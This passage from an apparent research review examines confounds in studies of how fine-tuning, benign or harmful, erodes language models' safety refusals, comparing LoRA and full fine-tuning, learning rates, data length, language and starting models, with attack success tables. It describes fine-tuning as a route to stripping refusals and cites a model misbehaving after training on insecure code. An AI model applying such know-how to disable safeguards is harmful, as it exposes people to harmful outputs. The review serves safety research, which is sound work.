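The first bracket is the effect of the data, which the researcher wants to measure. The second is the effect of the method on benign data. In the example at the start of this section, the second bracket was 73 percentage points. A study with this design could therefore report a large difference even if harmful data did no more damage than benign data. The reverse design, with LoRA for the harmful data and full fine-tuning for the benign data, could hide a large difference.

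The same design would also confound a study of how fine-tuning erodes safety. In the LoRA arm, which uses the benign data, the weight change has rank at most r in each adapted matrix and is zero everywhere else. A researcher who compared the two sets of weights might conclude that benign data cause concentrated damage and harmful data cause diffuse damage, even though the training methods would have guaranteed much of that difference regardless of the data.

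Using the same method for both datasets removes this confound, but the result may hold only for that method. For example, LoRA could protect a model's safety well against benign data but hardly at all against harmful data. The gap between the datasets would then be larger under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. Testing for this requires four arms, one for each combination of dataset and method.

### Tuning matches most of LoRA's protection

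Kim and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on one benign dataset, Dolly. They also included the fully fine-tuned model from their search for safer settings. Lower scores are safer in every column except the last, where a higher score means better responses to harmless prompts.

| Training on Dolly | AdvBench | SafetyInstruct | RealToxicityPrompts | WildJailbreak, harmful | WildJailbreak, harmless |
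|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, default settings | 15.96% | 8.6 | 5.66 | 57.50 | 80.48 |
| LoRA | 3.72% | 4.7 | 5.66 | 44.40 | 73.33 |
| Full, tuned settings | 4.62% | 5.0 | 6.37 | 48.85 | 74.76 |

On AdvBench, LoRA cut the attack success rate by 12.2 points. Tuning without any limit on rank cut it by 11.3 points, 93% as much. The remaining difference between LoRA and the tuned model is about five of the 520 test prompts, too few to rank them. A researcher who saw only the first two rows would probably credit LoRA with preventing most of the damage.

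LoRA kept more of an advantage on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, where tuning achieved about two thirds of LoRA's improvement. But LoRA also had the lowest score of the three on harmless prompts, so, like the tuned models, it may simply have learned less from Dolly.

Kim and colleagues attribute LoRA's result to its limit on the size of the weight changes, which fits their argument that smaller changes preserve safety. But LoRA limits the rank of the change, and a low-rank change can still be very large if the learning rate is high enough. They don't report the rank or learning rate of their LoRA run, so we can't tell whether the rank limit protected the model or the training settings were just mild.

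### LoRA's protection weakens with more data

*When Safety Routing Breaks* compares LoRA and full fine-tuning on different amounts of benign data. The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from versions of each with extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They fine-tuned each model on 100 to 5,000 Alpaca examples, then tested it on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions from the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over two random seeds.

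| Starting model | Before | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 + 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 + 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 + 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
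| Qwen2.5 + 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

Full fine-tuning did most of its damage within the first 100 examples, and in five of the six rows the rate was lower after 5,000 examples than after 100. With LoRA, the rate was higher after 5,000 in every row. Between 100 and 5,000 examples, the gap between the methods shrank from 73 points to 26 for the original Llama model, but only from 59 to 49 for the original Qwen model. LoRA therefore still did much less damage to that Qwen model than full fine-tuning did at 5,000 examples.

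Researchers studying benign fine-tuning could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on their fine-tuning method and dataset size. Benign data appear harmless to Llama 3.1's safety with LoRA and 100 examples, but harmful with LoRA and 5,000 examples or with full fine-tuning at either size.

The researchers suggest that LoRA limits changes to the part of the network that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal, and that small changes still accumulate over a long run. But their LoRA and full fine-tuning runs also differed in training strength. Full fine-tuning used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 20, while LoRA used 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 32. LoRA's learning rate was only four times as high, and LoRA took fewer steps, about 16 compared with 25 for 100 examples. By the tenfold rule, the matching rate for full fine-tuning would have been 2 × 10⁻⁵. That was the lower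 of the two rates in Qi and colleagues' Alpaca runs, and it did about half as much damage as the higher one.

Full fine-tuning also damaged general knowledge more than LoRA did, which suggests that it was the harsher treatment. The original Llama model scored 68.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Full fine-tuning lowered this to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0%, little better than guessing, after 5,000. With LoRA, the model still scored 65.3% after 5,000 examples. A developer who wanted a useful model would have discarded the fully fine-tuned one and tried a lower learning rate.

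However, harsh training can't easily explain the whole gap. The Qwen model with 256 extra safety examples scored 74.0% on MMLU before fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered its score to 70.9%, and LoRA on 5,000 examples lowered it to 71.6%. The general damage was about equal, yet the attack success rate was 72.4% after full fine-tuning and 21.2% after LoRA. The comparison is crude because the runs used very different amounts of data, but it suggests that LoRA damaged refusal less than full fine-tuning did, a difference that MMLU scores don't capture. Full fine-tuning at several lower learning rates would show how much of LoRA's advantage remains.

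### What a proper search for the learning rate can change

Alderete and colleagues ran the kind of controlled comparison that the safety studies lack, but on a different problem. They trained classifiers to label prompts as safe or unsafe, so their results measure how well a model learns that task and don't directly measure whether a chat model stops refusing. Their main test used a 400-million-parameter model and 15 random seeds for each method. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts.

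Before training, they decided to call LoRA and full fine-tuning equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lay entirely within 2 percentage points of zero. They first used conventional learning rates, with LoRA's ten times as high as full fine-tuning's. Then they tried six rates for each method, chose the best by accuracy on a separate set of prompts, and repeated the test.

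| Learning rates (LoRA, full) | LoRA | Full | Full minus LoRA | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional: 2 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 82.57% | 84.63% | +2.06 | 1.17 to 2.95 | Inconclusive |
| Selected: 5 × 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 84.45% | 84.07% | −0.37 | −0.75 to 0.00 | Equivalent |

At the conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning appeared to be better, and the interval excluded zero, which many papers would have reported as a finding. After the search, the difference disappeared, and the two methods would have counted as equivalent even with a margin of 1 point.

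The best rates still differed by a factor of ten, but both conventional rates were four times too high, which hurt LoRA much more than full fine-tuning. At the conventional rates, LoRA scored 3.4 points below its best result in the search, and full fine-tuning scored 0.2 points below its best. LoRA also varied more between seeds at its conventional rate, with a standard deviation of 1.99 points compared with 0.65 at the selected rate. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when the ratio between the learning rates is right, because a poorly chosen rate may hurt one method more than the other.

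In another experiment by Alderete and colleagues, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning depended on what the training examples contained. They trained a text-generating model of the same size to write a verdict, with or without a one-sentence reason after it. Without the reason, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2.65 points. Adding the reason raised LoRA's accuracy by 4.0 points and full fine-tuning's by only 1.3, which closed the gap. A sentence of the same length with no relevant content did not help LoRA. These runs used the conventional learning rates, and the effect might have been smaller with better-tuned ones. Harmful and benign datasets often differ in the kinds of answers they contain, so a comparison made with one method may not hold for the other.

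### Searching for the worst case with both methods

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched systematically over training settings to study their effect on safety. They tested 21 open-weight models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, under several kinds of harmful and benign training. For each model and kind of training, they ran 40 trials, varying settings such as the learning rate, the number of steps and, for LoRA, the rank. The learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, a range that includes suitable values for both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

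They discarded every trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. From the rest, they kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts a refusal as 0. The capability limit matters for comparing methods because, without it, the most harmful result for Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning came from a model whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%.

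For harmful data, the mean StrongREJECT score was 0.82 with full fine-tuning and 0.81 with LoRA. LoRA's low rank evidently does little to protect a model from harmful data once each method has suitable settings. But both means are high, and methods that remove refusal at different speeds can reach the same score when the search allows enough steps, so the two may still differ in short or gentle runs.

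Hossain and colleagues found that on benign data, both LoRA and full fine-tuning made models more harmful with little loss of capability. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average benign score was 0.35, compared with 0.85 for malicious tampering of all kinds. The benign and harmful fine-tuning runs each used 1,350 examples and the same search, so differences in training effort are a much less likely explanation for this gap than for the one in the 2023 study. But the benign average combines LoRA with full fine-tuning. It would be 0.35 if both methods scored 0.35, or if one scored 0.10 and the other 0.60, so it can't show whether LoRA protects against benign data in particular.

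The search chose the most damaging acceptable trial for benign data, as it did for harmful data. An ordinary developer would choose settings for performance on the intended task and might see much less damage. The scores therefore compare the worst damage each kind of data can do, which is a legitimate comparison but doesn't show how much damage usually occurs.

### Equal scores can come from different changes

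Even when LoRA and full fine-tuning produce equally harmful models, they may have changed the weights differently. Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025), cited by Alderete and colleagues, trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six classification tasks until LoRA's accuracy was close to that of full fine-tuning. They then broke each weight matrix into its singular directions, the separate input and output patterns that together make up what the matrix does. They found that LoRA had added strong new directions nearly at right angles to the original ones, and that these new directions caused forgetting.

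Nobody has shown that the same happens when a chat model stops refusing. If it does, a researcher who examined only LoRA-trained models could wrongly attribute these new directions to the harmful or benign data. The researcher could not detect this error from the near-identical scores of 0.82 and 0.81, because they measure only the models' answers.

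## What else differs between the two datasets besides harmfulness?

Harmful and benign datasets usually come from different sources, so they differ in many ways besides harmfulness. For example, one might contain a hundred long answers written by a language model, and the other fifteen thousand short answers written by office workers. Any of these differences could change how much safety a model loses, even when the training settings are identical.

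| Property of the data | How harmful and benign data may differ | How this could affect safety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | Tens to a few thousand, against tens of thousands | Changes the number of training steps and the variety of the examples |
| Answer length and format | Step-by-step instructions, against short facts or mixed tasks | Changes which words of an answer get most of the training |
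| Prompt template and system prompt | Each dataset tends to have its own | The model may learn behaviour that appears only with the same wording |
| Language | English, against the language of a local product | Safety may change more in one language than in another |
| Author of the answers | People, another model or the model itself | Unfamiliar writing may push the weights further in a consistent direction |
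| The model's first reaction to the prompts | It refuses most harmful prompts and almost no ordinary ones | Training on answers to refused prompts works directly against refusal |

### Length, format and system prompt

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on six datasets of 476 to 52,002 examples. Two were harmful, and the others were Alpaca and three datasets on law, cybersecurity and engineering. They then attacked each model with three automated methods that alter harmful requests to get past safety training. The average attack success rate was 18.8% for the original model, between 20.0% and 21.7% after fine-tuning on the four datasets without explicitly harmful content, and 42.5% and 61.7% after fine-tuning on the two harmful ones.

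Answer length predicted the attack success rate about as well as toxicity did. The rank correlation, which reaches 1 when two quantities always rise together, was 0.714 for answer length, 0.708 for prompt toxicity and 0.701 for answer toxicity. Six datasets are too few to separate these influences. Length could also help explain why one of the two harmful datasets did more damage than the other, since its examples average 311 tokens and the other's average 111.

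Within benign data, Guan and colleagues found the opposite relationship. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on random benign examples from different length bands, and answers of fewer than four tokens did exceptional damage to safety. The resulting model was not very useful to an attacker, because it had learned to reply in a word or two. The researchers were looking for unusual examples that damage safety, but more than 90% of the examples their first method picked had very short answers, so they had to adjust the method for length before they could study anything else about the examples.

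Fine-tuning on short answers may erode safety because chat models largely settle whether to refuse in the first few tokens of a reply. Training programs commonly average the loss over all the answer tokens, so the first five tokens make up half of the loss for a ten-token answer but only 2.5% for a 200-token answer. A set of short answers therefore concentrates the training on the opening tokens, where refusals begin.

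Longer answers can be associated with more damage in one collection of datasets and less in another, so a researcher can't correct for length by assuming that longer answers are always worse. Format may matter too. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), whom Fraser and colleagues cite, found that benign examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics tended to do the most damage. Harmful answers are often numbered instructions, so a harmful dataset and a benign one may differ in layout as much as in content.

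The system prompt could explain a large disagreement between two studies of identity-shifting data. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on these data and measured a harmfulness rate of 72.1%, using the same identity-giving system prompt in training and testing. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang and colleagues trained three newer models on identity-shifting data and put the AdvBench requests to every model in one fixed way. The average harmfulness scores were between 1.00 and 1.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. If their test left out the identity prompt, the scores may be low because the models learned to be obedient only when that prompt was present. The studies also used different models and training methods, so the system prompt is only one possible explanation.

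### Training a model on its own answers

Fraser and colleagues tested whether the content of benign data causes the damage or any fine-tuning would. In their main experiment, they trained two models on 14,624 examples from each of Dolly and Alpaca, with five random seeds, and tested every resulting model on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

They then kept the Dolly and Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with ones that Llama-3.2-1B had written itself. Training the model on its own answers reduced its safety far less than training on the original ones. With the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer after one epoch but ended up slightly less safe than it started.

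This control kept the questions, the number of examples, LoRA and the compressed 4-bit weights the same, so none of them is enough to cause the damage without the original answers. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from the newness of the training content.

"Newness" could include several differences, however, because the replacement answers could differ from the originals in facts, tone, length and layout all at once. People wrote Dolly's original answers, but an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's, as Guan and colleagues note, although Fraser and colleagues call both sets human-written. Both sets damaged safety more than answers from the model being fine-tuned, so the relevant difference seems to be whether that model wrote the answers, not whether a person did.

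There is also a mathematical reason to expect little change when a model trains on its own answers. Suppose the model produces each answer a to a question u by sampling from its own probabilities, p(a | u). The average gradient of the loss at the start of training is then

−Σ p(a | u) ∇ log p(a | u) = −Σ ∇p(a | u) = −∇1 = 0,

where the sum runs over all possible answers, whose probabilities always add up to 1. Individual batches still produce gradients, and Adam turns even small ones into steps of ordinary size, but at first these steps have no consistent direction. The control therefore removes most of the systematic training along with the new content. It can't tell us whether Dolly's answers damage safety because of what they contain or because they push the weights steadily in some direction, as many other unfamiliar texts might.

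Fraser and colleagues describe Llama-3.2-1B as instruction-tuned, but they link to the base version. If they used the base version, training on Dolly may have taught the model to answer questions of every kind rather than made it stop refusing.

Even the comparison between Dolly and Alpaca, which used equal numbers of examples and steps, did not match the amount of text. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, and paid $37.95 for a run on Dolly and $17.42 for one on the Alpaca subset. They attribute the difference to Dolly's larger number of tokens. If the price was proportional to tokens, Dolly had about 2.2 times as many.

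### Unlearning refusal without harmful content

Harmful fine-tuning both trains the model to answer requests it used to refuse and gives it practice in writing harmful answers. Ordinary benign data do neither, so comparing the two kinds of data can't show which of these causes the damage.

Wang and colleagues separated them by training models on harmless requests whose wording made refusal more likely, each paired with an ordinary, harmless answer. The models thus learned to answer where they had been inclined to refuse, without training on any harmful answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after 300 steps of LoRA training, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring the AdvBench responses from 1 to 5.

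| Training data | Training prompts refused, before → after | Average harmfulness on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and answers | 98.0% → 1.0% | 4.64 |
| Harmless requests worded to draw refusals | 34.2% → 1.9% | 2.82 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected for the damage they do | 2.0% → 1.0% | 1.59 |
| Ordinary Alpaca examples | not reported | 1.13 |

The other two models showed the same pattern. Fine-tuning on harmless requests worded to draw refusals brought average harmfulness to 2.56 for Llama-3.2-3B and 2.08 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 1.04 and 1.00 for ordinary Alpaca examples. Training against refusal can therefore damage safety even when the training data contains no harmful content.

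The Llama-3.1-8B model trained on these harmless requests answered 94% of the AdvBench requests without a refusal phrase, but its answers were much less harmful on average than those of the model trained on harmful data (2.82 versus 4.64). The remaining gap can't be attributed to learning harmful content alone, because the harmful data also gave the model far more training against refusal. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 98.0% of the harmful training prompts and only 34.2% of the harmless ones.

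Wang and colleagues found that the effect carried over to harmful requests only when the model was strongly inclined to refuse the training prompts and no simple surface cue marked those prompts out. In one experiment with such a cue, the model initially refused 94% of the training prompts, but its attack success rate after training was only 5%. With the same material but no predictable cue, the initial refusal rate was 91% and the attack success rate was 69%. With no predictable cue but an initial refusal rate of only 33%, the attack success rate was 11%. The cue likely prevents the effect from carrying over because a model can learn to answer whenever it sees the cue and keep treating all other requests as before.

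Their best-controlled experiment paired the same 100 harmless answers with four differently worded sets of requests. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions. After 250 training steps on each, average harmfulness was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively, compared with 1.00 for the original wording. The length, format, author and number of the answers didn't change, so they can't explain this trend. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small step from 1.62 to 1.72 may be chance, but the overall rise is less likely to be.

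The experiment can't separate the effect of refusal from the effect of resemblance to harmful requests. A harmless request that a model refuses probably sounds like a harmful one, and that similarity may be why the effect carries over to real harmful requests. On Llama-3.2-3B, simply paraphrasing the requests also raised the attack success rate, from 4% to 16%, though the wording that drew refusals raised it to 94%.

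To test whether training against refusal causes the damage, Wang and colleagues kept the reworded requests but changed the answers to refusals. If the explanation is right, this training should leave the model safe. The attack success rate fell to zero, but one version of the model also refused every ordinary harmless request, and another refused 66.5% of them. The result can't confirm the explanation because the models refused most or all harmless requests too, and Wang and colleagues describe the question as unresolved.

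### Does it matter which benign examples a researcher picks?

Guan and colleagues attribute severe safety damage from benign data to unusual examples. They ranked examples by gradient size, adjusted for length, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100. The average harmfulness score was 3.47 for Alpaca examples and 3.71 for Dolly examples, about as high as after fine-tuning on explicitly harmful examples. With random Alpaca examples, the score was only 1.13.

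*When Safety Routing Breaks* disputes the importance of selection. It ranks Alpaca examples by how much their gradients conflict with safety, using two published methods, one from Guan and colleagues. It reports that random, high-conflict and low-conflict sets of 100 examples all damage safety to a comparable degree. However, the detailed results, attack success rates for versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, cover only the random and low-conflict sets.

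| Starting model | Random | Low conflict, ranked by similarity to harmful data | Low conflict, ranked by the method of Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 76.20% | 52.70% | 66.67% |
| Llama 3.1 + 256 safety examples | 83.00% | 54.20% | 61.82% |
| Llama 3.1 + 10,000 safety examples | 63.40% | 54.55% | 70.61% |

The highest rate in the table, 83.00%, came from random examples. In five of the six comparisons, the low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones, by 9 to 29 points, so "comparable" is too strong a word. The table better supports the paper's narrower claim that conflict affects how severe the damage is, but severe damage can happen without it.

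That still leaves a real disagreement about random examples, which did no measurable damage in one study and broke the model in the other. The published recipes don't explain it, because they are the same: full fine-tuning on 100 examples for five epochs, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 20. (Guan and colleagues used two processors and give some batch sizes per processor, so their batch may really have been 40. That would have cut the number of steps from 25 to 15.)

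The scoring doesn't explain it either. The lowest possible score in the study by Guan and colleagues is 1, so an average of 1.13 means that at most 13% of the responses scored higher, and no reasonable conversion turns that into an attack success rate of 76%.

The most obvious remaining difference is the starting model, although unreported details such as the prompt template could also matter. A smaller test by Guan and colleagues on Qwen2-7B-Instruct gives a hint of the model's effect. Random examples gave an average of 1.63 on Qwen2, compared with 1.13 on Llama 2, even though the learning rate was lower for Qwen2. Selected examples gave 3.22 on Qwen2.

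Both studies may be right about their own models. Selecting examples can make a large difference when random ones leave a model intact, but little difference when almost any 100 examples break it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* contains a setting that could test this. LoRA training on 100 random examples left the original Llama 3.1 model with an attack success rate of only 2.4%, so high-conflict examples would have plenty of room to raise it.

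Selection also creates a problem for studies of mechanism. One common method picks the benign examples whose gradients most resemble those of harmful examples. If training on these examples changes a model's weights in much the same way as training on harmful data, the selection may have caused much of that similarity, and the finding may not hold for benign data in general.

### Some benign data do almost no damage

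Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on a third instruction dataset, ORCA, which Microsoft Research built around detailed explanations from GPT-4. They sampled 15,000 and 50,000 examples to match the sizes of Dolly and Alpaca. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 0% for the smaller sample and 0.19%, or one request in 520, for the larger, compared with 15.96% for Dolly and 18.46% for Alpaca. The models trained on ORCA scored 4.83 and 5.04 on MT-Bench, so their safety didn't come from a loss of general ability.

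The number of examples can't explain this result. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA is more similar to safety data, but its similarity score was only 0.013 on a scale that runs to 1, which they judged too low to fully explain the result.

In the experiment by Fraser and colleagues, ORCA's careful explanations may have been more like Llama 2's own answers than Dolly's were, and so changed the model less. ORCA could also contain refusals or warnings, which Qi and colleagues removed from Alpaca and Dolly. Or the keyword scoring may be partly responsible, since a model that has learned to write long explanations has more chances to use a phrase that counts as a refusal. Rescoring the same responses with a judge model would be an easy way to test that last explanation.

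Language can change the outcome even when the meaning of the data stays the same. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, researchers translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models on each version with LoRA, using three random seeds, and tested them on SORRY-Bench in English and in the training language.

Gemma-3-4B-IT hardly changed after training on the English version, but after training on the Portuguese one, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Testing only in English would have missed this damage, because after training in other languages, the model generally complied with harmful requests in English less often than before.

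The four-fold figure compares the model with its own starting point in Portuguese, so it doesn't mean that Portuguese data are four times as harmful as English data. Models usually complied less often in other languages than in English to begin with, which makes large ratios easier to reach. For example, rises from 5% to 20% and from 25% to 100% are both four-fold.

Other models behaved differently. Llama-3.2-3B complied more often in English after training in any of the nine languages, but in the training language itself, it did so for only four of the nine. Qwen3-0.6B mostly complied less often, perhaps because it had become worse at answering anything. Comparing a benign dataset in one language with a harmful dataset in another would therefore introduce an error whose direction depends on the model.

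### Datasets that differ only in harmfulness

In these experiments, whether the model initially refuses the prompts is especially hard to separate from whether the answers are harmful. These two properties give four combinations.

| | Harmless answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model at first answers the prompts | Ordinary benign data, such as Alpaca | Ordinary coding requests with insecure code as the answer |
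| Model at first refuses the prompts | The reworded requests of Wang and colleagues | Ordinary harmful data |

Most comparisons of benign and harmful fine-tuning set Alpaca or Dolly against typical harmful data, so both the requests and the answers differ. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) instead paired ordinary requests with harmful answers. They trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then misbehaved on many unrelated questions. Training the same model separately on each of the four combinations, with the same settings, would show how much harmful requests and harmful answers each contribute and whether they reinforce each other.

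To isolate the effect of the answers' content, a researcher could use the same prompts in both datasets, with harmful answers in one and harmless answers in the other. A question about getting into a locked car, for instance, can be answered either way. The same author, human or machine, should write both answers, with equal length and the same layout. The harmless answers also need to avoid refusals and warnings, because those would act as safety training. Guan and colleagues found that adding as few as five safety examples to a damaging dataset made the resulting model less harmful. Excluding refusals and warnings rules out many prompts, since some harmful requests have no helpful harmless answer.

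Two sets of answers can be equal in length but differ in how familiar they are to the model. The researcher can check this before training by measuring the starting model's loss on each set, and can report how many of each dataset's prompts that model refuses. Both datasets should use the same template and system prompt, and testing with and without that system prompt would show whether the damage to safety depends on it. If the training data are not in English, the safety test should cover both English and the training language.

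The comparison also needs more than one benign dataset. Kim and colleagues would have measured a clear loss of safety from benign data if they had used only Dolly or Alpaca, but almost none if they had used only ORCA.

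## Which starting model and which reference model should be used?

Every comparison of fine-tuning data needs a starting model, where training begins, and a reference model, against which the researcher measures change. These are often the same checkpoint. Qi and colleagues, for example, started from Llama-2-7b-Chat and compared each fine-tuned model with it. That comparison shows how much safety each model lost, but finding out whether the model went back to behaving like its base model requires testing the base model too.

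### Floor and ceiling effects

A starting model that already complies with most harmful requests has little safety left to lose, so a ceiling effect can make very different datasets appear equally damaging. A floor effect can occur in a model that refuses very firmly, because training can weaken its tendency to refuse without yet making it give harmful answers.

A formula in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) shows why both happen. It describes how supervised fine-tuning changes the probability p that a model gives a safe answer. In simplified form, one small training step changes p by

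Δp ≈ p(1 − p) × push,

where the push depends on the training data and on the model's existing tendencies. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model is equally likely to answer safely or unsafely, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. The same push therefore has about 25 times as much visible effect in the middle of the range as near either end.

If the push stays constant, training multiplies the odds of compliance by a fixed factor. Suppose a mild dataset multiplies them by 7 and a strong one by 50. The table shows what a researcher would measure from four starting points.

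| Compliance before training | After the mild dataset | After the strong dataset | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.5% | under 1 |
| 1% | 6.6% | 33.6% | 27 |
| 30% | 75.0% | 95.5% | 21 |
| 90% | 98.4% | 99.8% | 1 |

The datasets differ by the same amount in every row, but the difference is easy to see only in the middle two. Different starting rates can also create a false difference between arms. If one arm starts at 0.01% and the other at 1%, the same strong dataset produces 0.5% in the first and 33.6% in the second. Both arms should therefore start from the same checkpoint.

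Real models vary this much too. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned seven starting models on the same 4,000 unsafe examples with the same settings. Five were the developers' instruct models, and the other two were Llama base models that the researchers had trained on safe answers. GPT-4o-mini scored responses to AdvBench requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

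| Starting model | Its base model | Before harmful training | After | Rise | Rise as a share of the gap to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, instruct | 4.27 | 1.74 | 3.41 | 1.67 | 66% |
| Llama-2 7B, safe answers only | 4.27 | 3.54 | 3.84 | 0.30 | 41% |
| Llama-3.2 1B, instruct | 4.13 | 2.80 | 4.07 | 1.27 | 95% |
| Llama-3.2 1B, safe answers only | 4.13 | 3.41 | 3.79 | 0.38 | 53% |
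| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, instruct | 3.27 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 0.54 | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B, instruct | 2.53 | 1.47 | 2.16 | 0.69 | 65% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, instruct | 1.90 | 1.30 | 2.12 | 0.82 | 137% |

The two Llama-2 rows share the same base model and the same harmful data, but the rise is more than five times as large in the first. A researcher who used only the second starting model might conclude that harmful fine-tuning has little effect. That model was already at 3.54, so it had less than half as much room to get worse as the instruct model. This only partly explains the difference, because its rise was about a fifth of the maximum possible, while the instruct model's was about half.

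### Why Llama 2 alone is not enough

Much of the evidence on benign fine-tuning comes from Llama-2-7b-Chat, including the main results of Qi and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Guan and colleagues. This model is convenient because it refuses almost every plainly worded harmful request, so any loss of safety is easy to see. But it may not be typical. As the previous section described, fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples left its safety intact but undermined the safety of a newer Llama model under nearly the same recipe.

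Llama 2 also differs from some other models in where its safety came from. Its base model scored 4.27 in the table above, so later training must have supplied nearly all of its safety. The Qwen-2.5 7B base model scored only 1.90. If fine-tuning returned each model to its base, Llama 2 would become very harmful and Qwen only slightly more harmful. Two studies using different models would then report very different effects from the same mechanism.

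Qwen can also be used to test whether fine-tuning makes a model more harmful than its base model, which is hard to test on Llama 2. Harmful fine-tuning raised Qwen-2.5 7B's harmfulness score to 2.12, above the base model's 1.90, so a return to the base model's behaviour can't fully explain that result. If benign fine-tuning raised the score no higher than 1.90, that would be some evidence that the two kinds of data work differently. Llama 2's base model already scores close to the top of the scale, so a fine-tuned model has little room to exceed it. Ponkshe and colleagues used mathematics problems as their benign data, but their main results report the resulting models' accuracy, not their harmfulness.

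### When a base model looks safe because it doesn't answer

A base model may score low on harmfulness without any tendency to refuse. Hossain and colleagues found that, before any tampering, the base version of Mistral-7B had a StrongREJECT score of 0.31 and the instruct version had a score of 0.64. They attribute the gap mainly to the base model's poor instruction-following, so it is weak evidence that instruction training made Mistral less safe.

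They read ten responses from each of several models to check. The counts below omit two responses from the Llama-3 8B base model, one from before tampering and one from after, which appear in none of the categories. Direct replies are not necessarily harmful.

| Base model | Replies to the request, directly or after continuing it | Continues the request without replying | Refuses | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
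| Mistral-7B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B after LoRA tampering | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3 1B | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-3 1B after LoRA tampering | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3 8B after LoRA tampering | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B after LoRA tampering | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mistral and the two Llama models became more harmful largely because they learned to reply, since they had hardly refused anything beforehand. If a researcher trained these base models on harmful question-and-answer pairs in one arm and on ordinary prose in the other, only the first arm would teach them to answer questions. The harmful data would then appear to destroy safety that the models barely had before training.

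Qwen3-4B has the opposite problem, since it refused four of the ten requests as a base model. Huang and colleagues left Qwen3-8B-Base out of their safety measurements because, they noted, the released checkpoint already incorporates safety alignment. A model with "base" in its name may therefore have had safety training, so researchers should measure its refusal rate before assuming it has had none.

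This complicates the claim that a fine-tuned model "reverts to its base". Suppose a chat model complies with 5% of harmful requests, while its base model and the fine-tuned model both comply with 40%. The match could be a coincidence. The base model might ramble in response to the other 60%, while the fine-tuned model politely refuses them. A better test would check whether the two models answer the same requests, and in the same way.

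A third useful reference would be the same base model after instruction training on data that contains no refusals. This model would have learned to answer questions but not to decline them. A fine-tuned chat model that has lost only its refusals should resemble this reference more than it resembles the raw base model.

### Do instruct models end up more harmful than base models?

The answer depends on the model family. Hossain and colleagues tampered with base and instruct versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, searching for the most damaging settings each time. After malicious tampering, the instruct versions were less harmful than the base versions for Qwen3 but more harmful for Llama 3. The table shows average StrongREJECT scores from a small scoring model, which gave the same ordering as GPT-4o-mini.

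| Model | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |

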